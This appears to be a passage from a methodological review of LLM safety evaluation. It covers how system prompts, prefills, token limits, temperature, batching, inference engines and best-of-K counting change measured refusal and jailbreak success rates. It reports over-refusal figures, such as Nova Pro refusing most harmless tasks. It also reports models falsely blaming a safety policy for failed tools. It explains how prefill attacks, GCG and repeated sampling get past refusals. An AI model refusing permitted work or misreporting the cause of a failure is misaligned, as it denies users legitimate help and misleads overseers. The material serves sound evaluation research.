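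| Model | Original prompt | No system prompt | Researcher persona | User vouched for | Refuse when in doubt |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 97.2 | 94.4 | 97.2 | 100 | 100 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 80.6 | 80.6 | 83.3 | 87.2 | 80.6 |
| Mistral Large 3 | 0.6 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 35.6 |
| DeepSeek R1 | 0 | 15.0 | 7.8 | 4.4 | 31.1 |
| Amazon Nova Pro | 0.6 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 86.7 |

The original prompt asked the model to be a helpful biology assistant and give complete answers. For Mistral and Nova Pro, using a neutral system prompt or none made no real difference. An instruction to refuse anything that could plausibly help with biological harm made a very large difference.

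One system prompt also raised Nova Pro's refusal rate on harmless tasks from zero to at least 60%. The model refused 156 times out of 180 overall (86.7%). Only 120 of the 180 replies were to tasks in the two riskier tiers, so at least 36 of the 60 replies to harmless tasks were refusals.

The two Claude models' refusal rates hardly changed. Anthropic's interface returned most of their refusals as filtered content, and Weidener and colleagues infer that a filter outside the model was deciding when to refuse. Claude Sonnet's results on the harmless tier support this, because it refused 41.7% of the time with both the original and the strict prompt, although the rate had room to rise. Its refusal rate on harmless tasks rose to 61.7% when the system prompt described the user as a credentialed researcher. The confidence intervals for these two rates overlap (30.1–54.3 and 49.0–72.9) and are based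 on only 12 tasks, but the researchers say the intervals don't overlap and therefore treat the rise as a real effect.

DeepSeek R1's row is the least reliable. One of the three judges labelled more than half of the replies it saw as non-responsive, even when they contained long technical answers. The main study had counted that label as a refusal. Under that rule, R1 refused 93.3% of the time with no system prompt and 77.2% with the strict one, so the strict prompt seemed to make it more compliant. When the researchers dropped the label for this test, the strict prompt seemed to make R1 less compliant. A different set of judges also scored the first column, so R1's jump from 0% to 15% may not be due to the missing prompt.

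### More willing to refuse, or better at telling requests apart

A system prompt that raises the refusal rate on harmful requests may have made the model better at recognising harm, or just quicker to refuse everything. Gupta and Tanwisuth (2026), in *System Prompts Affect Response Bias More Than Discriminability in LLM Safety*, separated the two with a method from psychology called signal detection theory. Write H for the refusal rate on unsafe requests, FA for the refusal rate on safe ones, and z for the function that turns a rate into a position on the standard normal curve (50% becomes 0, and 84% becomes about 1). Then

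d′ = z(H) − z(FA)

c = −½ × [z(H) + z(FA)]

A higher d′ means the model's refusals better separate unsafe requests from safe ones, and a lower c means the model is more likely to refuse in general.

They wrote 72 system prompts in eight families, including ones that favour answering, refusing or asking for clarification, and tested them on 13 models, including GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5. The choice of family explained about 29% of the variation in c that other factors did not explain, but only 8% for d′. Average c fell from 0.553 with the answering prompts to 0.302 with the refusing prompts, and it fell for all 13 models. More detailed instructions also made models readier to refuse, but did not reliably increase d′.

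If d′ stays at 2.37, roughly the study's average, lowering c from 0.553 to 0.302 raises the refusal rate from about 74% to 81% on unsafe requests and from about 4% to 7% on safe ones. An evaluation with only harmful requests would show a seven-point safety improvement, even though the model had become no better at telling unsafe requests from safe ones.

The details are uncertain for several reasons. Ten open-weight models answered 850 requests each, but the three proprietary ones answered 30 or fewer in this analysis. The main pattern still held when Gupta and Tanwisuth restricted every model to the same 28 requests. The judge was a small Llama model that was given only the reply. Its labels matched a human rater's on 72 of 105 replies, but on only 5 of the 27 that the rater labelled as safe help. The analysis counts safe help as a non-refusal, although the category includes declining and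 then offering an alternative. It also leaves out the condition with no system prompt, so it compares system prompts with one another but doesn't estimate the effect of adding one.

Two smaller experiments also found that safety prompts change how models reply. In *Do Reasoning LLMs Refuse What They Infer in Long Contexts?* (2026), a safety prompt improved the safety score of all three models tested, while its effect on replies to 100 sensitive but harmless queries varied by model. *Guardrails as Scapegoats* (2026) tested four models with software tools, some of which the researchers had made fail. All four blamed a safety policy for the failure more often when the system prompt contained safety language. There were only 15 such replies, but a judge that looks for refusals would probably count all of them as caution.

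Differences in system prompts could make comparisons between defences unfair. Suppose a team trains a model to resist attacks, using system message A throughout, and the training may set how readily the model refuses at a level that suits A. If another team tests the model under message B, which makes it refuse less readily, it will look both less robust and less over-cautious. Comparing it with a rival defence tested under A would then be unfair on both measures. *AdversariaLLM* describes this possibility as a hypothetical and gives no measurements. The studies above show that a system prompt can shift both robustness and over-caution in ordinary models, but none of them trained a defence under one message and then measured both under another. The effect is likely, but its size is unknown.

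### Two results that seem to conflict

In SORRY-Bench, adding a system prompt lowered compliance. But when Beyer and colleagues removed the system message from Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, the success rate of the GCG attack fell from 77% to 47%. A system prompt appears to make a model safer in the first experiment and less safe in the second.

Much of the conflict comes from differences in what each experiment held fixed. Xie and colleagues sent the same wording under every condition and judged one reply. Beyer and colleagues ran a new GCG search for each set-up and counted a success at any step. The first experiment measures how the model treats a given request, and the second measures how easily a search finds some wording that works. A system message could lower the first number and raise the second without contradiction. The experiments also used different Llama versions, requests and judges.

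This doesn't explain why the search would do worse without the system message, and neither paper tests a reason. One possible reason has some indirect support. Beyer and colleagues argue that a model looks more robust than it is when its natural way of agreeing differs from the fixed opening that GCG optimizes for. Removing the system message might change how Llama 3.1 starts a compliant reply, which would give the search a harder target, but that change is conjecture.

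Another guess is that the words "helpful assistant" make the model more likely to comply. The SORRY-Bench figures are evidence against this, because a helpfulness prompt halved compliance for the closely related Llama-3-8b-instruct. Researchers could settle much of this by testing attack strings found with the system message when it is absent, and strings found without it when it is present.

### Why the first words of a reply matter so much

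The largest changes in the SORRY-Bench table come from the prefill. This may be because safety training mostly changes how a model starts its reply and has much less effect on what it would write later, as Qi, Panda and colleagues (2024) argue in *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep*.

Normally, a model draws the first token of its reply from a distribution that depends only on the prompt x. With a prefill of k tokens, it draws its first free token from

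P(yₖ₊₁ | x, y₁, …, yₖ)

where someone else has already chosen y₁ to yₖ. The usual place for a refusal has gone by before the model makes any choice.

Refusals usually start with the same few words. On a benchmark of 330 harmful instructions, 96.1% of Llama-2-7B-Chat's replies began with "I cannot" or "I apologize". Qi and colleagues started the replies of the model's base version, which has had no safety training, with "I apologize, but I cannot". Harmful replies fell from 68.6% to 2.1%. For Gemma-7B's base version, they fell from 85.4% to 1.0%. A model can therefore look safe just by learning to open with an apology, because its training on ordinary text already makes it likely to continue with a refusal.

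To check whether trained models rely on this shortcut, the researchers fed harmful answers to the base and safety-trained versions and compared their next-token probabilities at each position. They measured the difference between the two probability distributions with the Kullback–Leibler divergence. The divergence was much larger over the first few tokens than later on, so once a harmful answer was under way, the two versions predicted similar continuations. As the researchers prefilled more tokens of a harmful answer, the safety-trained models' rate of harmful replies rose from near zero to over 50%.

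They trace this to training. The people who write example replies have no reason to write one that begins by helping and then refuses. In reinforcement learning, the model is rewarded for replies it wrote itself, and once those nearly always open with a refusal, training rarely changes what the model would write after a different opening.

The best evidence that depth matters comes from an experiment in which Qi and colleagues trained a model on examples that start with harmful text and then turn into a refusal. The trained model differed from its base version at later token positions too, and it often resisted prefills and some other attacks better.

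This account also fits the trailing-space results, since the space in effect forced a one-token opening. It may also explain why a short system prompt can matter so much, because the prompt only has to shift the first few tokens. The explanation for system prompts is an extrapolation, since the experiments varied the opening of the reply and not the system prompt.

### Prefills on current models

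Open-weight models remain vulnerable to prefill attacks. Struppek, Gleave and Pelrine (2026), in *Exposing the Systematic Vulnerability of Open-Weight Models to Prefill Attacks*, tested 50 models on 179 clearly harmful requests. For most models in a subset of six large, recent ones, the most effective single type of prefill succeeded on between 74% and more than 90% of requests. Qwen3-Next Thinking was more resistant, but the attacks still succeeded on 75% of requests when success with any type of prefill counted. Larger models were generally no more robust than smaller ones from the same family.

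These percentages are not comparable with the SORRY-Bench column, because even the single-type figure is based on five tries per request, and the combined figure is based on 115. When Struppek and colleagues allowed the same number of tries without a prefill, DeepSeek-R1 produced a harmful reply to 83% of the requests, so most of its near-100% score with prefills did not depend on them.

The provider of a hosted model determines whether developers can prefill its replies. Anthropic used to recommend prefilling, and its guide *Prefill Claude's response for greater output control* presents it as a way to enforce a format or skip a preamble. Anthropic now documents that models without prefill support, including Claude models from version 4.6 onwards, return an error when sent a prefill.

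A harness may hide that change. Agno's *Run Claude 4.6+ reliably across Anthropic, Bedrock, Vertex AI, and LiteLLM* (2026) describes an update that automatically adds a user message whenever a conversation for one of these models ends with an assistant message. This keeps ordinary applications running, but in a safety evaluation the same code would run a true prefill test on an older Claude model and an ordinary conversation with an extra user turn on a newer one. Part of any drop in the success rate between the two models would then come from the change of test.

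## Reply length, sampling temperature and numerical variation

A prefill fixes how a reply starts. A length limit fixes where it stops, and the judge can grade only the text in between.

### Where the reply stops

Cutting off a reply can make it look more or less harmful than it is. Suppose a model answers the fake-charity request with "Sure, here is a plan", writes two sentences about registering a charity, and then refuses to help with fraud. If the harness stops the reply after 20 tokens, the judge sees the agreement but not the refusal. Another reply might spend 200 tokens on charity law before explaining the fraud, so with a 150-token limit the judge would see only the harmless part.

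A short limit on reply length can raise or lower the attack success rate (ASR), depending on the judge. Some judges search the whole reply for refusal phrases and count a success if they find none. Under greedy decoding, raising the limit only adds text to the end of the reply, so it can add a refusal phrase but never remove one, and the ASR from these judges can only fall or stay level. With a judge that looks for harmful content, the ASR tends to rise with the limit, because a longer reply leaves more room for the harmful part. HarmBench's written criteria, for instance, exclude vague or very short instances of a behaviour, so a reply that ends just after an agreeing opening should count as a failure.

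In 2024 Mazeika and colleagues measured how reply length affects the phrase-search judges that earlier papers had used. Changing only the number of generated tokens changed the ASR by up to 30%, and by the argument above, shorter replies should get higher scores. Earlier papers had used different token limits, so their scores were not comparable. HarmBench set the limit at 512 tokens, which was meant to be long enough for the score to stabilize, and included a trained classifier that depends less on length.

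A phrase search that finds "I cannot" labels the reply a refusal regardless of what follows, so a longer reply does not correct a wrong label. When Mazeika and colleagues tested judges on replies that refuse first and then supply the harmful material, the phrase search was right 45.2% of the time and their own classifier 95.7%.

Replies that agree first and refuse later seem to be rare when nobody forces the opening words. In *Refusal-Gated Decoding*, Howard, Su and colleagues (2026) built a detector that recognises a refusal from its first words and tested it on seven models. It missed between 2.5% and 20.3% of refusals under greedy decoding, depending on the model. Only 4.3% of the missed refusals opened as if complying, which is less than 1% of all refusals. But the replies stopped at 128 tokens, so a model that would have started refusing after that counted as complying.

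Cutting replies off early is most likely to create false successes in evaluations that use prefills or attacks such as GCG, which aim for an agreeing opening. Beyer and colleagues point out that a model can produce the whole target opening and still "recover" with a safe answer. The same can happen after a prefill.

An evaluator can limit how many tokens the target model generates, limit how many the judge reads, or let the model finish. A generation limit keeps compute use predictable, but 512 tokens can hold different amounts of text for different models because their tokenizers split it differently. Counting in the judge's tokens removes that difference but still cuts replies short. Beyer and colleagues see arguments for both kinds of limit but prefer complete replies, up to the end-of-turn token, because that is closest to what people get from a chat service. Practice still varies, and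 the 2026 studies in this section used limits of 128, 512 and 2,048 tokens for ordinary chat models.

### When reasoning uses up the limit

Reasoning models write out their working before they answer, and this working usually counts towards the token limit, even where the provider hides it. *Do Thinking Tokens Help with Safety?* (2026) splits each output into a thinking trace and a final answer and labels only the answer. If a model runs out of tokens while thinking, there is therefore no final answer to label.

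*Online Shift Detection and Conformal Adaptation for Deployed Safety Classifiers* (2026) tested o3, o4-mini and Gemini 2.5 Pro as safety judges on 50 adversarial and 50 benign prompts. With a limit of 16 tokens, the models used every token on reasoning and returned empty strings. With 500 tokens, all three performed almost perfectly. The test did not measure refusals, and 16 tokens is an extreme limit, but a target model can run out of tokens in the same way.

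A low token limit may affect some prompts more than others. For o3 at its low reasoning setting, the study estimates that about 59 tokens are enough to get a valid score on more than 90% of benign inputs, while adversarial inputs need about 164. A limit between those two values would mostly lose scores for adversarial inputs, which a safety test needs most.

The harness must then give the empty reply a label. *0%, 45%, or 99%* (2026), a study of guardrails, automatically counts empty replies as refusals because a provider's filter may have blocked the answer. That is reasonable for a filter, but if a reasoning model's replies were empty because its length limit was too low, the same rule would give an ASR of zero and make the model look extremely safe. A set of harmless requests would expose the error, since the model would seem to refuse those too. *Online Shift Detection* recommends treating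 empty replies as test failures. None of these papers measured how often the problem has distorted published refusal rates.

HarmBench's 512-token limit dates from before reasoning models were common. *The Silent Hyperparameter* (Pape, Evertz and Schönherr, 2026) allowed ordinary models 2,048 tokens and reasoning models 32,768.

Cutting the reasoning short could also change whether a model refuses. *Where Do Reasoning Models Refuse?* (2025) found that the model's choice between refusing and complying varied much less when the researchers held one reasoning trace fixed. The decision is evidently not settled before the reasoning begins, so much of the randomness in these models' refusals comes from the reasoning.

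### What temperature does

At each step the model gives every token i in its vocabulary a score zᵢ. The softmax formula turns the scores into probabilities, with the temperature T as a divisor:

pᵢ = exp(zᵢ/T) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ/T)

Suppose only three tokens could start a reply, "I" with a score of 4, "Sure" with a score of 1, and "Here" with a score of 0. Starting with "I" leads to "I can't help".

| Temperature | "I" | "Sure" | "Here" |
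|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 99.7% | 0.2% | 0.03% |
| 1 | 93.6% | 4.7% | 1.7% |
| 2 | 73.6% | 16.4% | 10.0% |

Temperature changes the gaps between the tokens' probabilities but not their ranking. Raising it from 1 to 2 increases the chance that a reply starts by agreeing from about 6% to 26%. At temperature 0 the formula would divide by zero, so the software skips it and always picks the most probable token, which is called greedy decoding.

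A real vocabulary has many thousands of tokens. High temperatures spread probability across all of them, which can turn the text into nonsense. Many systems therefore discard improbable tokens before sampling, and the cutoff they use also affects the score.

Most research on jailbreaks uses greedy decoding, although chat products normally sample. Beyer and colleagues argue that this makes models look safer than they are, because a model that refuses under greedy decoding may comply in some sampled replies. An attack that works under greedy decoding may also fail when the model samples. They recommend drawing several replies at realistic settings and judging each one.

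### How often the decision changes

*The Instability of Safety* (Larsen, 2026) measured how often a model makes different decisions on the same request. The study used 876 harmful requests, 491 from AdvBench and 385 from HarmBench, with no attack and no system prompt. Four open models answered each request 20 times, using five random seeds (the numbers that start the random number generator) at each of four temperatures. Replies could be up to 512 tokens long. Claude 3.5 Haiku labelled all 70,080 replies as refusing, partly complying or complying.

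A request flips if its five replies at one temperature do not all get the same label. The table shows the percentage of requests that flipped.

| Temperature | Gemma 3 12B | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen 3 8B | Qwen 2.5 7B | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4.9 | 5.1 | 12.0 | 9.2 | 7.8 |
| 0.3 | 9.9 | 12.7 | 17.6 | 15.4 | 13.9 |
| 0.7 | 11.3 | 17.2 | 18.6 | 20.1 | 16.8 |
| 1.0 | 12.6 | 23.6 | 18.4 | 22.8 | 19.4 |

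These percentages can seem more alarming than they are. If a model refuses a request 95% of the time, five replies will still disagree in about 23% of tests. Flips also go in both directions, so they can cancel out in an average. Full compliance was lowest at temperature 1.0, at 3.0% of replies, which Larsen suggests may reflect less coherent replies rather than better safety.

Much of the instability involves the middle label, partial compliance. Across all 20 settings, an average of 24.9% of requests flipped. This falls to 17.8% if partial compliance counts as compliance, and to 11.4% if it counts as refusal.

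Requests for copyrighted text were the least stable. In an exploratory analysis, Larsen sorted the requests by keyword and counted a request as unstable if fewer than 16 of its 20 replies shared a label. Of the 112 copyright requests, 89% were unstable, compared with 22% of the hacking requests and none of the 15 about self-harm. Evaluations that leave out HarmBench's copyright requests would probably have fewer flips than Larsen found.

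Larsen also reports that a single reply gets the same label as the majority of replies 92.5% of the time. This figure comes from Llama 3.1 8B alone, with a larger Llama model as the judge, and combines results from all four temperatures. Most benchmarks use one temperature, so the separate results for each temperature are more useful for them.

| Temperature | One reply per request | Three replies per request |
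|---|---|---|
| 0 | 98.7% | 99.7% |
| 0.3 | 95.1% | 97.4% |
| 0.7 | 92.8% | 96.0% |
| 1.0 | 90.3% | 94.8% |

Here each reply's label is compared with the majority label of all five replies at that temperature. The majority label, which the paper calls "ground truth", is only the model's most common behaviour according to the judge. Each tested reply is also one of the five, which raises the agreement somewhat.

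Larsen concludes that one reply per request is not enough for a reliable assessment. This is right for measuring how a model handles a particular request, but less convincing for a benchmark average. One reply per request gives an unbiased estimate of the average rate at that temperature, and the binomial interval already includes sampling noise because it treats each result as a single random draw. A majority vote can also hide risk. A model that complied with each request 40% of the time would score close to 0% if the evaluator took the majority of many replies.

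Sampling more replies to each request makes the average score more precise and shows which requests are borderline. It also lets an evaluator count a request as a success if any attempt succeeds, which is more likely when the outcome changes between attempts.

### Refusals at temperature 2

Larsen tested temperatures up to 1.0, while Howard and colleagues went up to 2.0 with seven Qwen, Gemma and Llama models. They used 2,650 prompts from JailbreakBench, XSTest and WildJailbreak. A model should refuse about half of them. They discarded improbable tokens to keep the text readable, and classified each reply as a refusal or not by majority vote of three safety classifiers.

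One study took the prompts that each model refused under greedy decoding and sampled ten replies to each. At temperature 2.0, an average of 91.9% of the refusals persisted, ranging from 84.0% for Qwen 3.8 27B on WildJailbreak to 97.9% for Gemma 4 12B on JailbreakBench. Depending on the model, 14.5% to 38.2% of the refused prompts received at least one coherent reply that was not a refusal.

Howard and colleagues selected prompts that the model had refused, so randomness could only reduce the number of refusals in that group. The group excluded prompts that moved from an answer to a refusal, so the missing 8% does not measure a rise in ASR. Some of the lost refusals were also mistakes, because the group included harmless prompts that the model had wrongly refused. In a separate group of prompts, to which the model gave a harmless greedy answer, between 0.7% and 1.4% of the replies sampled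 at temperature 2.0 were harmful.

The first few tokens of a reply matter when temperature changes, as they do with prefills. Qwen 2.5 7B refused 91 of JailbreakBench's harmful requests under greedy decoding and began 87 of those refusals with the same apology. At temperature 2.0, 43% of its samples diverged from the greedy opening within four tokens, and about half of these no longer matched any refusal opening on the researchers' list. Yet about 93% of its refusals remained refusals at that temperature, so many of the unmatched samples must have refused in other words. A judge that checks for stock phrases could count some of them as compliance and exaggerate the effect of temperature.

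Howard and colleagues propose a remedy in which the system first starts a greedy reply. If that reply is a refusal, the user receives it. Otherwise, the system discards it and samples as usual. This raised the share of refusals that survived from 91.9% to 98.3%. A greedy test of a product with this check would come close to showing which requests it refuses. Other products need to be tested at the temperature that users get.

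### Why greedy replies can differ

Between 4.9% and 12.0% of Larsen's requests flipped at temperature 0, where the seed should make no difference. Greedy decoding doesn't sample randomly, but the token scores it compares can vary slightly between runs.

Numerical variation comes from rounding. Computers store numbers with a limited number of digits, so the order in which they add numbers can change the total. With four significant digits, 1000 + 0.4 rounds to 1000, and adding another 0.4 still gives 1000. Adding the two small numbers first gives 0.8, and 1000 + 0.8 rounds to 1001. A graphics processor adds long lists of numbers to produce each score, and how it groups them can depend on how many requests it is handling at once.

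The resulting numerical differences are usually too small to matter. But when two tokens have almost the same score, a tiny shift can change which one scores higher. The rest of the reply then follows from a different token and can end up completely different. If the change comes near the start of the reply, it can turn a refusal into an answer.

How often the text changes depends heavily on the model. Larsen found that all five greedy replies were identical on 73.4% of requests for Llama 3.1 8B but only 17.6% for Qwen 2.5 7B. Most of these changes did not affect the decision, which flipped on only 9.2% of Qwen's requests.

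Some of the flips came from the judge, which ran at its default temperature rather than 0 and sometimes gave different labels to identical text. This happened on 9 of the 154 requests for which Qwen's five replies matched exactly, and on 1 of 643 such requests for Llama. At least 9 of Qwen's 81 flips were therefore judge noise. If the same rate applied to all 876 requests, noise would explain about 51 of the 81, although requests with identical replies may not be typical. The flip rates at temperature 0 probably overstate how often the models' behavior changed.

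### Batches and padding

Harnesses usually process requests in batches to save time. The prompts in a batch differ in length, so the software adds padding tokens to the shorter ones. The model is supposed to ignore the padding, and the real tokens have to keep their proper positions. Errors in handling the padding or the positions can change replies much more than rounding does.

*AdversariaLLM* compared greedy replies generated in batches with replies to the same prompts processed one at a time. Llama 3.1 8B reproduced its 256-token reference reply 19% of the time with the standard generation function in the Transformers library, and 71% of the time with the function in the paper's own toolbox. The paper says the deviations in popular models are significantly larger than expected from numerical precision, which suggests that the handling of unequal prompt lengths is a cause.

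For six models, the paper also gives the average number of tokens that matched the reference.

| Model | Standard function | AdversariaLLM's function |
|---|---|---|
| Ministral 8B | 23.05 | 40.95 |
| Zephyr 7B R2D2 | 0.45 | 109.95 |
| Phi-3 mini | 54.50 | 45.55 |
| Qwen2 7B | 23.70 | 30.15 |
| Llama 2 7B | 23.30 | 52.15 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 7.50 | 52.85 |

Zephyr R2D2, which HarmBench's researchers trained to resist attacks, usually went wrong at the first token under the standard function. Phi-3 did worse with the new function than with the standard one. The paper gives the gain as a factor of 2.12, but its averages, 22.1 and 55.6 tokens, differ by a factor of 2.5.

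These figures compare wording and do not show how many refusals changed. *A Paired Testing Protocol for Batch-Conditioned Refusal Robustness in LLM Serving* (Kadadekar, 2026) compared labels instead. Its first experiment ran three small models at temperature 0 with different batch sizes and other serving conditions, and scored 31,410 replies. Safety labels changed in 0.51% of cases, and labels on ordinary knowledge and reasoning questions changed in 0.14%. Kadadekar then read 63 of the apparent changes and found that only 17 were real. Most of the others were artefacts of automatic scoring, such as a refusal in different words. The corrected rate is about 0.16%, or less than one request in a benchmark of 500.

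The 0.16% is a small fraction of Larsen's flip rate at temperature 0, but the two studies counted different things and used different models, requests and judges. Kadadekar compared a label under one serving condition with the label under another, while Larsen counted any disagreement among five replies on a three-way scale. One human reader confirmed only about a quarter of Kadadekar's apparent changes, which is another reason to doubt that all of Larsen's flips at temperature 0 were real. Because only one person checked the changes, the 0.16% is approximate.

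A larger experiment with 15 models found safety flip rates from 0% to 2.39%, this time without a manual correction. The type of safety training didn't predict which models flipped more often. Flip rates did correlate, at 0.91, with how often a model's text changed at all between batch settings. There were 159 changes from compliance to refusal and 81 from refusal to compliance, so batching did not make these models less safe overall.

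On a shared server, a batch can include other people's requests. Kadadekar found no overall effect from the mix of requests, but the experiment could have missed an effect smaller than 4.7 percentage points, and it could confirm batch sharing in only 22.1% of cases. Of the 31 changes it did find, 28 were towards unsafe replies, whereas changes across the 15 models were more often towards safe ones, so neither result settles whether batching tends to make replies more or less safe.

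Kadadekar used vLLM, a widely used program for running models, to rerun 55 cases whose labels had previously changed. In vLLM's normal mode, 22 labels changed again. With an option that makes the calculation independent of batch size, neither the labels nor the text changed. The order of the arithmetic was therefore responsible for the changes in these small models on one type of processor. Kadadekar adds that quantization had a much larger effect than batching in companion studies on the same system.

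### Engines and hosts

Inference engines, such as vLLM, are programs that load a model's weights and generate text. Pape and colleagues counted 200 of them and tested five popular ones against the Transformers library, with the same weights, chat template, number format and processor. All runs used greedy decoding and a batch size of one, so batching could not explain any differences.

On JailbreakBench, the attack success rate of DeepSeek R1 Distill Qwen 7B, a small reasoning model, differed by 8.9 percentage points between the highest-scoring and lowest-scoring inference engines, while Llama 3.1 8B stayed robust. A typical pair of engines would differ by less, but a gap of 8.9 points could be mistaken for an improvement in safety.

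Pape and colleagues attribute the differences between engines to numerical drift from speed optimisations and to different default settings. Their results on school mathematics problems suggest that defaults can matter more than drift. The same DeepSeek model scored between 73.5% and 78.5% on five of the six engines but 61.9% on the sixth, Ollama. On a set of science questions, its outputs were on average more than 9,000 tokens shorter under Ollama than under Transformers. Tiny rounding errors seem unlikely to cause such a consistent shortfall. Evaluators can correct a default setting once they identify it.

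Reasoning models also departed from the reference text earlier than ordinary models. Their outputs are long, so a small difference has more room to grow before the decision to refuse, which comes at the end. The choice of engine rarely changed which model did better on the capability benchmarks. The order matched the Transformers order in 19 of 20 cases, and the exception involved two models with nearly equal scores.

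A commercial host adds layers that an evaluator cannot inspect, such as the filter that Weidener and colleagues suspected of causing the Claude models' refusals. Sending the same harmful requests to one open model through several commercial hosts would show how much the host alone affects the responses, but neither they nor Pape and colleagues did this.

Sometimes the host sends a request to a different model from the one named. *Permission Denied* (2026), a study of coding agents, recorded which model served each request addressed to Anthropic's Fable 5. The provider's safety mechanisms redirected 29.9% of the requests to a fallback model, and 27.6% of the 801 trials contained at least one reply from that model. Organisations that enrol for verified security work get a more permissive route. Two laboratories could therefore run the same test under the same model name and receive answers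 from different mixtures of models.

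## How many attempts are counted as one result

When a model refuses a request on one run and answers it on the next, the evaluator has to decide how to count that request. For a one-shot attack success rate (ASR), the harness generates and judges one reply per request. For a best-of-K ASR, it generates up to K replies and counts the request as a success if the judge labels any of them harmful. Papers call both numbers "attack success rate", although they can differ by more than 60 percentage points for the same attack on the same models.

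### The chance of at least one success

Suppose a request has probability p of getting a harmful reply on each attempt, and the attempts are independent. One attempt fails with probability 1 − p, so all K attempts fail with probability (1 − p)^K. The chance of at least one success is therefore

1 − (1 − p)^K

| Chance per attempt (p) | K = 10 | K = 50 | K = 392 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 1.0% | 4.9% | 32.4% |
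| 1% | 9.6% | 39.5% | 98.1% |
| 5% | 40.1% | 92.3% | over 99.9% |
| 20% | 89.3% | over 99.9% | over 99.9% |

The figure of 392 attempts comes from a published comparison described below. At p = 0.01, the model refuses 99 times out of 100, but someone who asks 392 times has about a 98% chance of getting at least one answer (1 − 0.99^392 ≈ 0.98). Counting a request only if all K attempts succeeded would instead push the score towards zero.

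Small values of p are also hard to rule out. If a model refuses the same request 100 times in a row, the 95% confidence interval for p still extends to 3.6%. If p were 3.6%, at least one of 392 attempts would almost certainly succeed.

The formula assumes that attempts are independent, and its prediction can be too high or too low when they aren't. Under greedy decoding, repeating a prompt returns nearly the same reply, so 392 attempts are little more likely to succeed than one. An attack that revises its prompt after each refusal may succeed more often than the formula predicts, because later attempts build on earlier ones.

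### Two models with the same one-shot score

The formula applies to one request, and a benchmark averages it over n requests that each have their own probability pᵢ:

best-of-K ASR = (1/n) × Σ [1 − (1 − pᵢ)^K]

The one-shot attack success rate (ASR) estimates only the average chance, across requests, that a single attempt succeeds, so it can't determine the best-of-K ASR. Suppose two models both have a one-shot ASR of 20%. The first has a 20% chance of complying with any request on each attempt. The second always complies with a fifth of the requests and never complies with the rest. With ten attempts per request, the first model's ASR rises to 1 − 0.8^10, or about 89%. The second model's ASR stays at 20% regardless of the number of attempts.

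For a given average success probability per attempt, the best-of-K ASR is highest when every request has the same probability. Raising the probability for a request that never succeeds makes a large difference, while the same increase for a request that already succeeds half the time adds little, because at least one of a few attempts would probably have succeeded anyway.

Real models seem to fall between the two examples. *Depth, Not Breadth* (2026) measured success for each request over 100 attempts and found two groups of requests, one that succeeded on nearly every attempt and a long tail that rarely succeeded. Many requests never succeeded.

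Feng, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling*, tried to predict how fast the ASR grows with more attempts. They assume that the pᵢ follow a Beta distribution, a flexible family of curves between 0 and 1 with two parameters, α and β. For large K, this gives

best-of-K ASR ≈ 1 − [Γ(α + β)/Γ(β)] × K^(−α)

where Γ is the gamma function, which extends factorials to fractions. The fraction in brackets is a constant, so α determines how fast the remaining failures disappear. A small α means that many requests have a probability close to zero, and those requests hold out longest.

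With α = 0.4 and β = 4, which the researchers use in a simulation, the ASR is about 9% for one attempt, 74% for best-of-100 and 89% for best-of-1,000. If every request had the same 9% chance of success, 100 attempts would raise the ASR to almost 100%.

Feng and colleagues used 100 attempts per request to predict the ASR at 1,000. Their abstract gives an average error of 1.66, against 12.04 for a simpler method (the introduction gives 1.25 for what appears to be the same result). The method would save a lot of computing, but it depends on the Beta assumption. *Depth, Not Breadth* fitted a version of the same model with an added group of requests that never succeed. This version still did not match the data at 100 attempts, so the paper drew no conclusions about larger numbers of attempts. An extrapolated ASR is therefore weaker evidence than a measured one, at least until someone checks the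 fit for the attack in question.

### 0.89 against 0.31

In 2023 Huang and colleagues introduced Generation Exploitation, an attack that changes the decoding settings but not the request. They compared it with GCG on Llama 2 13B Chat and reported attack success rates of 0.89 for Generation Exploitation and 0.31 for GCG. Chouldechova and colleagues later examined the descriptions of the two set-ups and found that the two rates measure different things.

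For GCG, the researchers ran the search for 500 steps on each request and generated a single reply with the final prompt, so the result is a one-shot ASR. For Generation Exploitation, they generated eight replies at each of 49 decoding settings, or 392 replies per request. A scoring model picked the most harmful-looking reply, and a separate judge decided whether it was a success. Choosing with the scoring model instead of the judge lowers the result only modestly, so the 0.89 for Generation Exploitation is close to a best-of-392 ASR.

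The comparison doesn't establish which attack is better, or whether they are equal. A fairer test could have drawn 392 of the 500 prompts that GCG produces along the way and counted a success if any of them worked. Chouldechova and colleagues liken the original test to a medical trial that compares two-year survival under one treatment with three-year survival under another.

### What temperature changes

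Huang and colleagues had also argued that some decoding settings make models more vulnerable. Chouldechova and colleagues reran the experiment on the 7B and 13B versions of Llama 2 Chat to separate the effect of the settings from that of the counting rule. They used the same 100 harmful requests and 49 settings, and added temperatures of 1.5 and 2.0. They drew 49 replies to each request at each setting, so they could compute both a one-shot and a best-of-49 ASR.

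For the 13B model, the one-shot attack success rate stayed near 0.2 except at the highest temperatures. The best-of-49 rate rose with temperature and when the decoding rule allowed more of the less likely tokens.

The success probabilities of individual requests explain the difference. As the temperature went up, many requests that had often succeeded became less likely to succeed, while others went from almost no chance of success to a small one. The average barely changed.

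| | Low temperature | High temperature |
|---|---|---|
| Two requests | succeed 100% of the time | succeed 80% of the time |
| Eight requests | never succeed | succeed 5% of the time |
| One-shot ASR | 20% | 20% |
| Best-of-49 ASR | 20% | about 94% |

Larsen's results fit this pattern, because flips became more common at higher temperatures without a rise in full compliance.

Chouldechova and colleagues conclude that decoding settings do not raise the ASR by themselves, and that the gain comes from generating varied replies and counting an attack as successful if any of them succeeds. The results for the 13B model support this conclusion well, but the 7B model's one-shot ASR rose more noticeably with temperature, so the settings seem to have had some effect of their own on that model.

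### Asking again as a baseline

Papers on new attacks usually include a baseline, the ASR for the original requests with no attack. If the attack gets 50 attempts and the baseline gets one, some of the attack's apparent advantage comes from the extra attempts.

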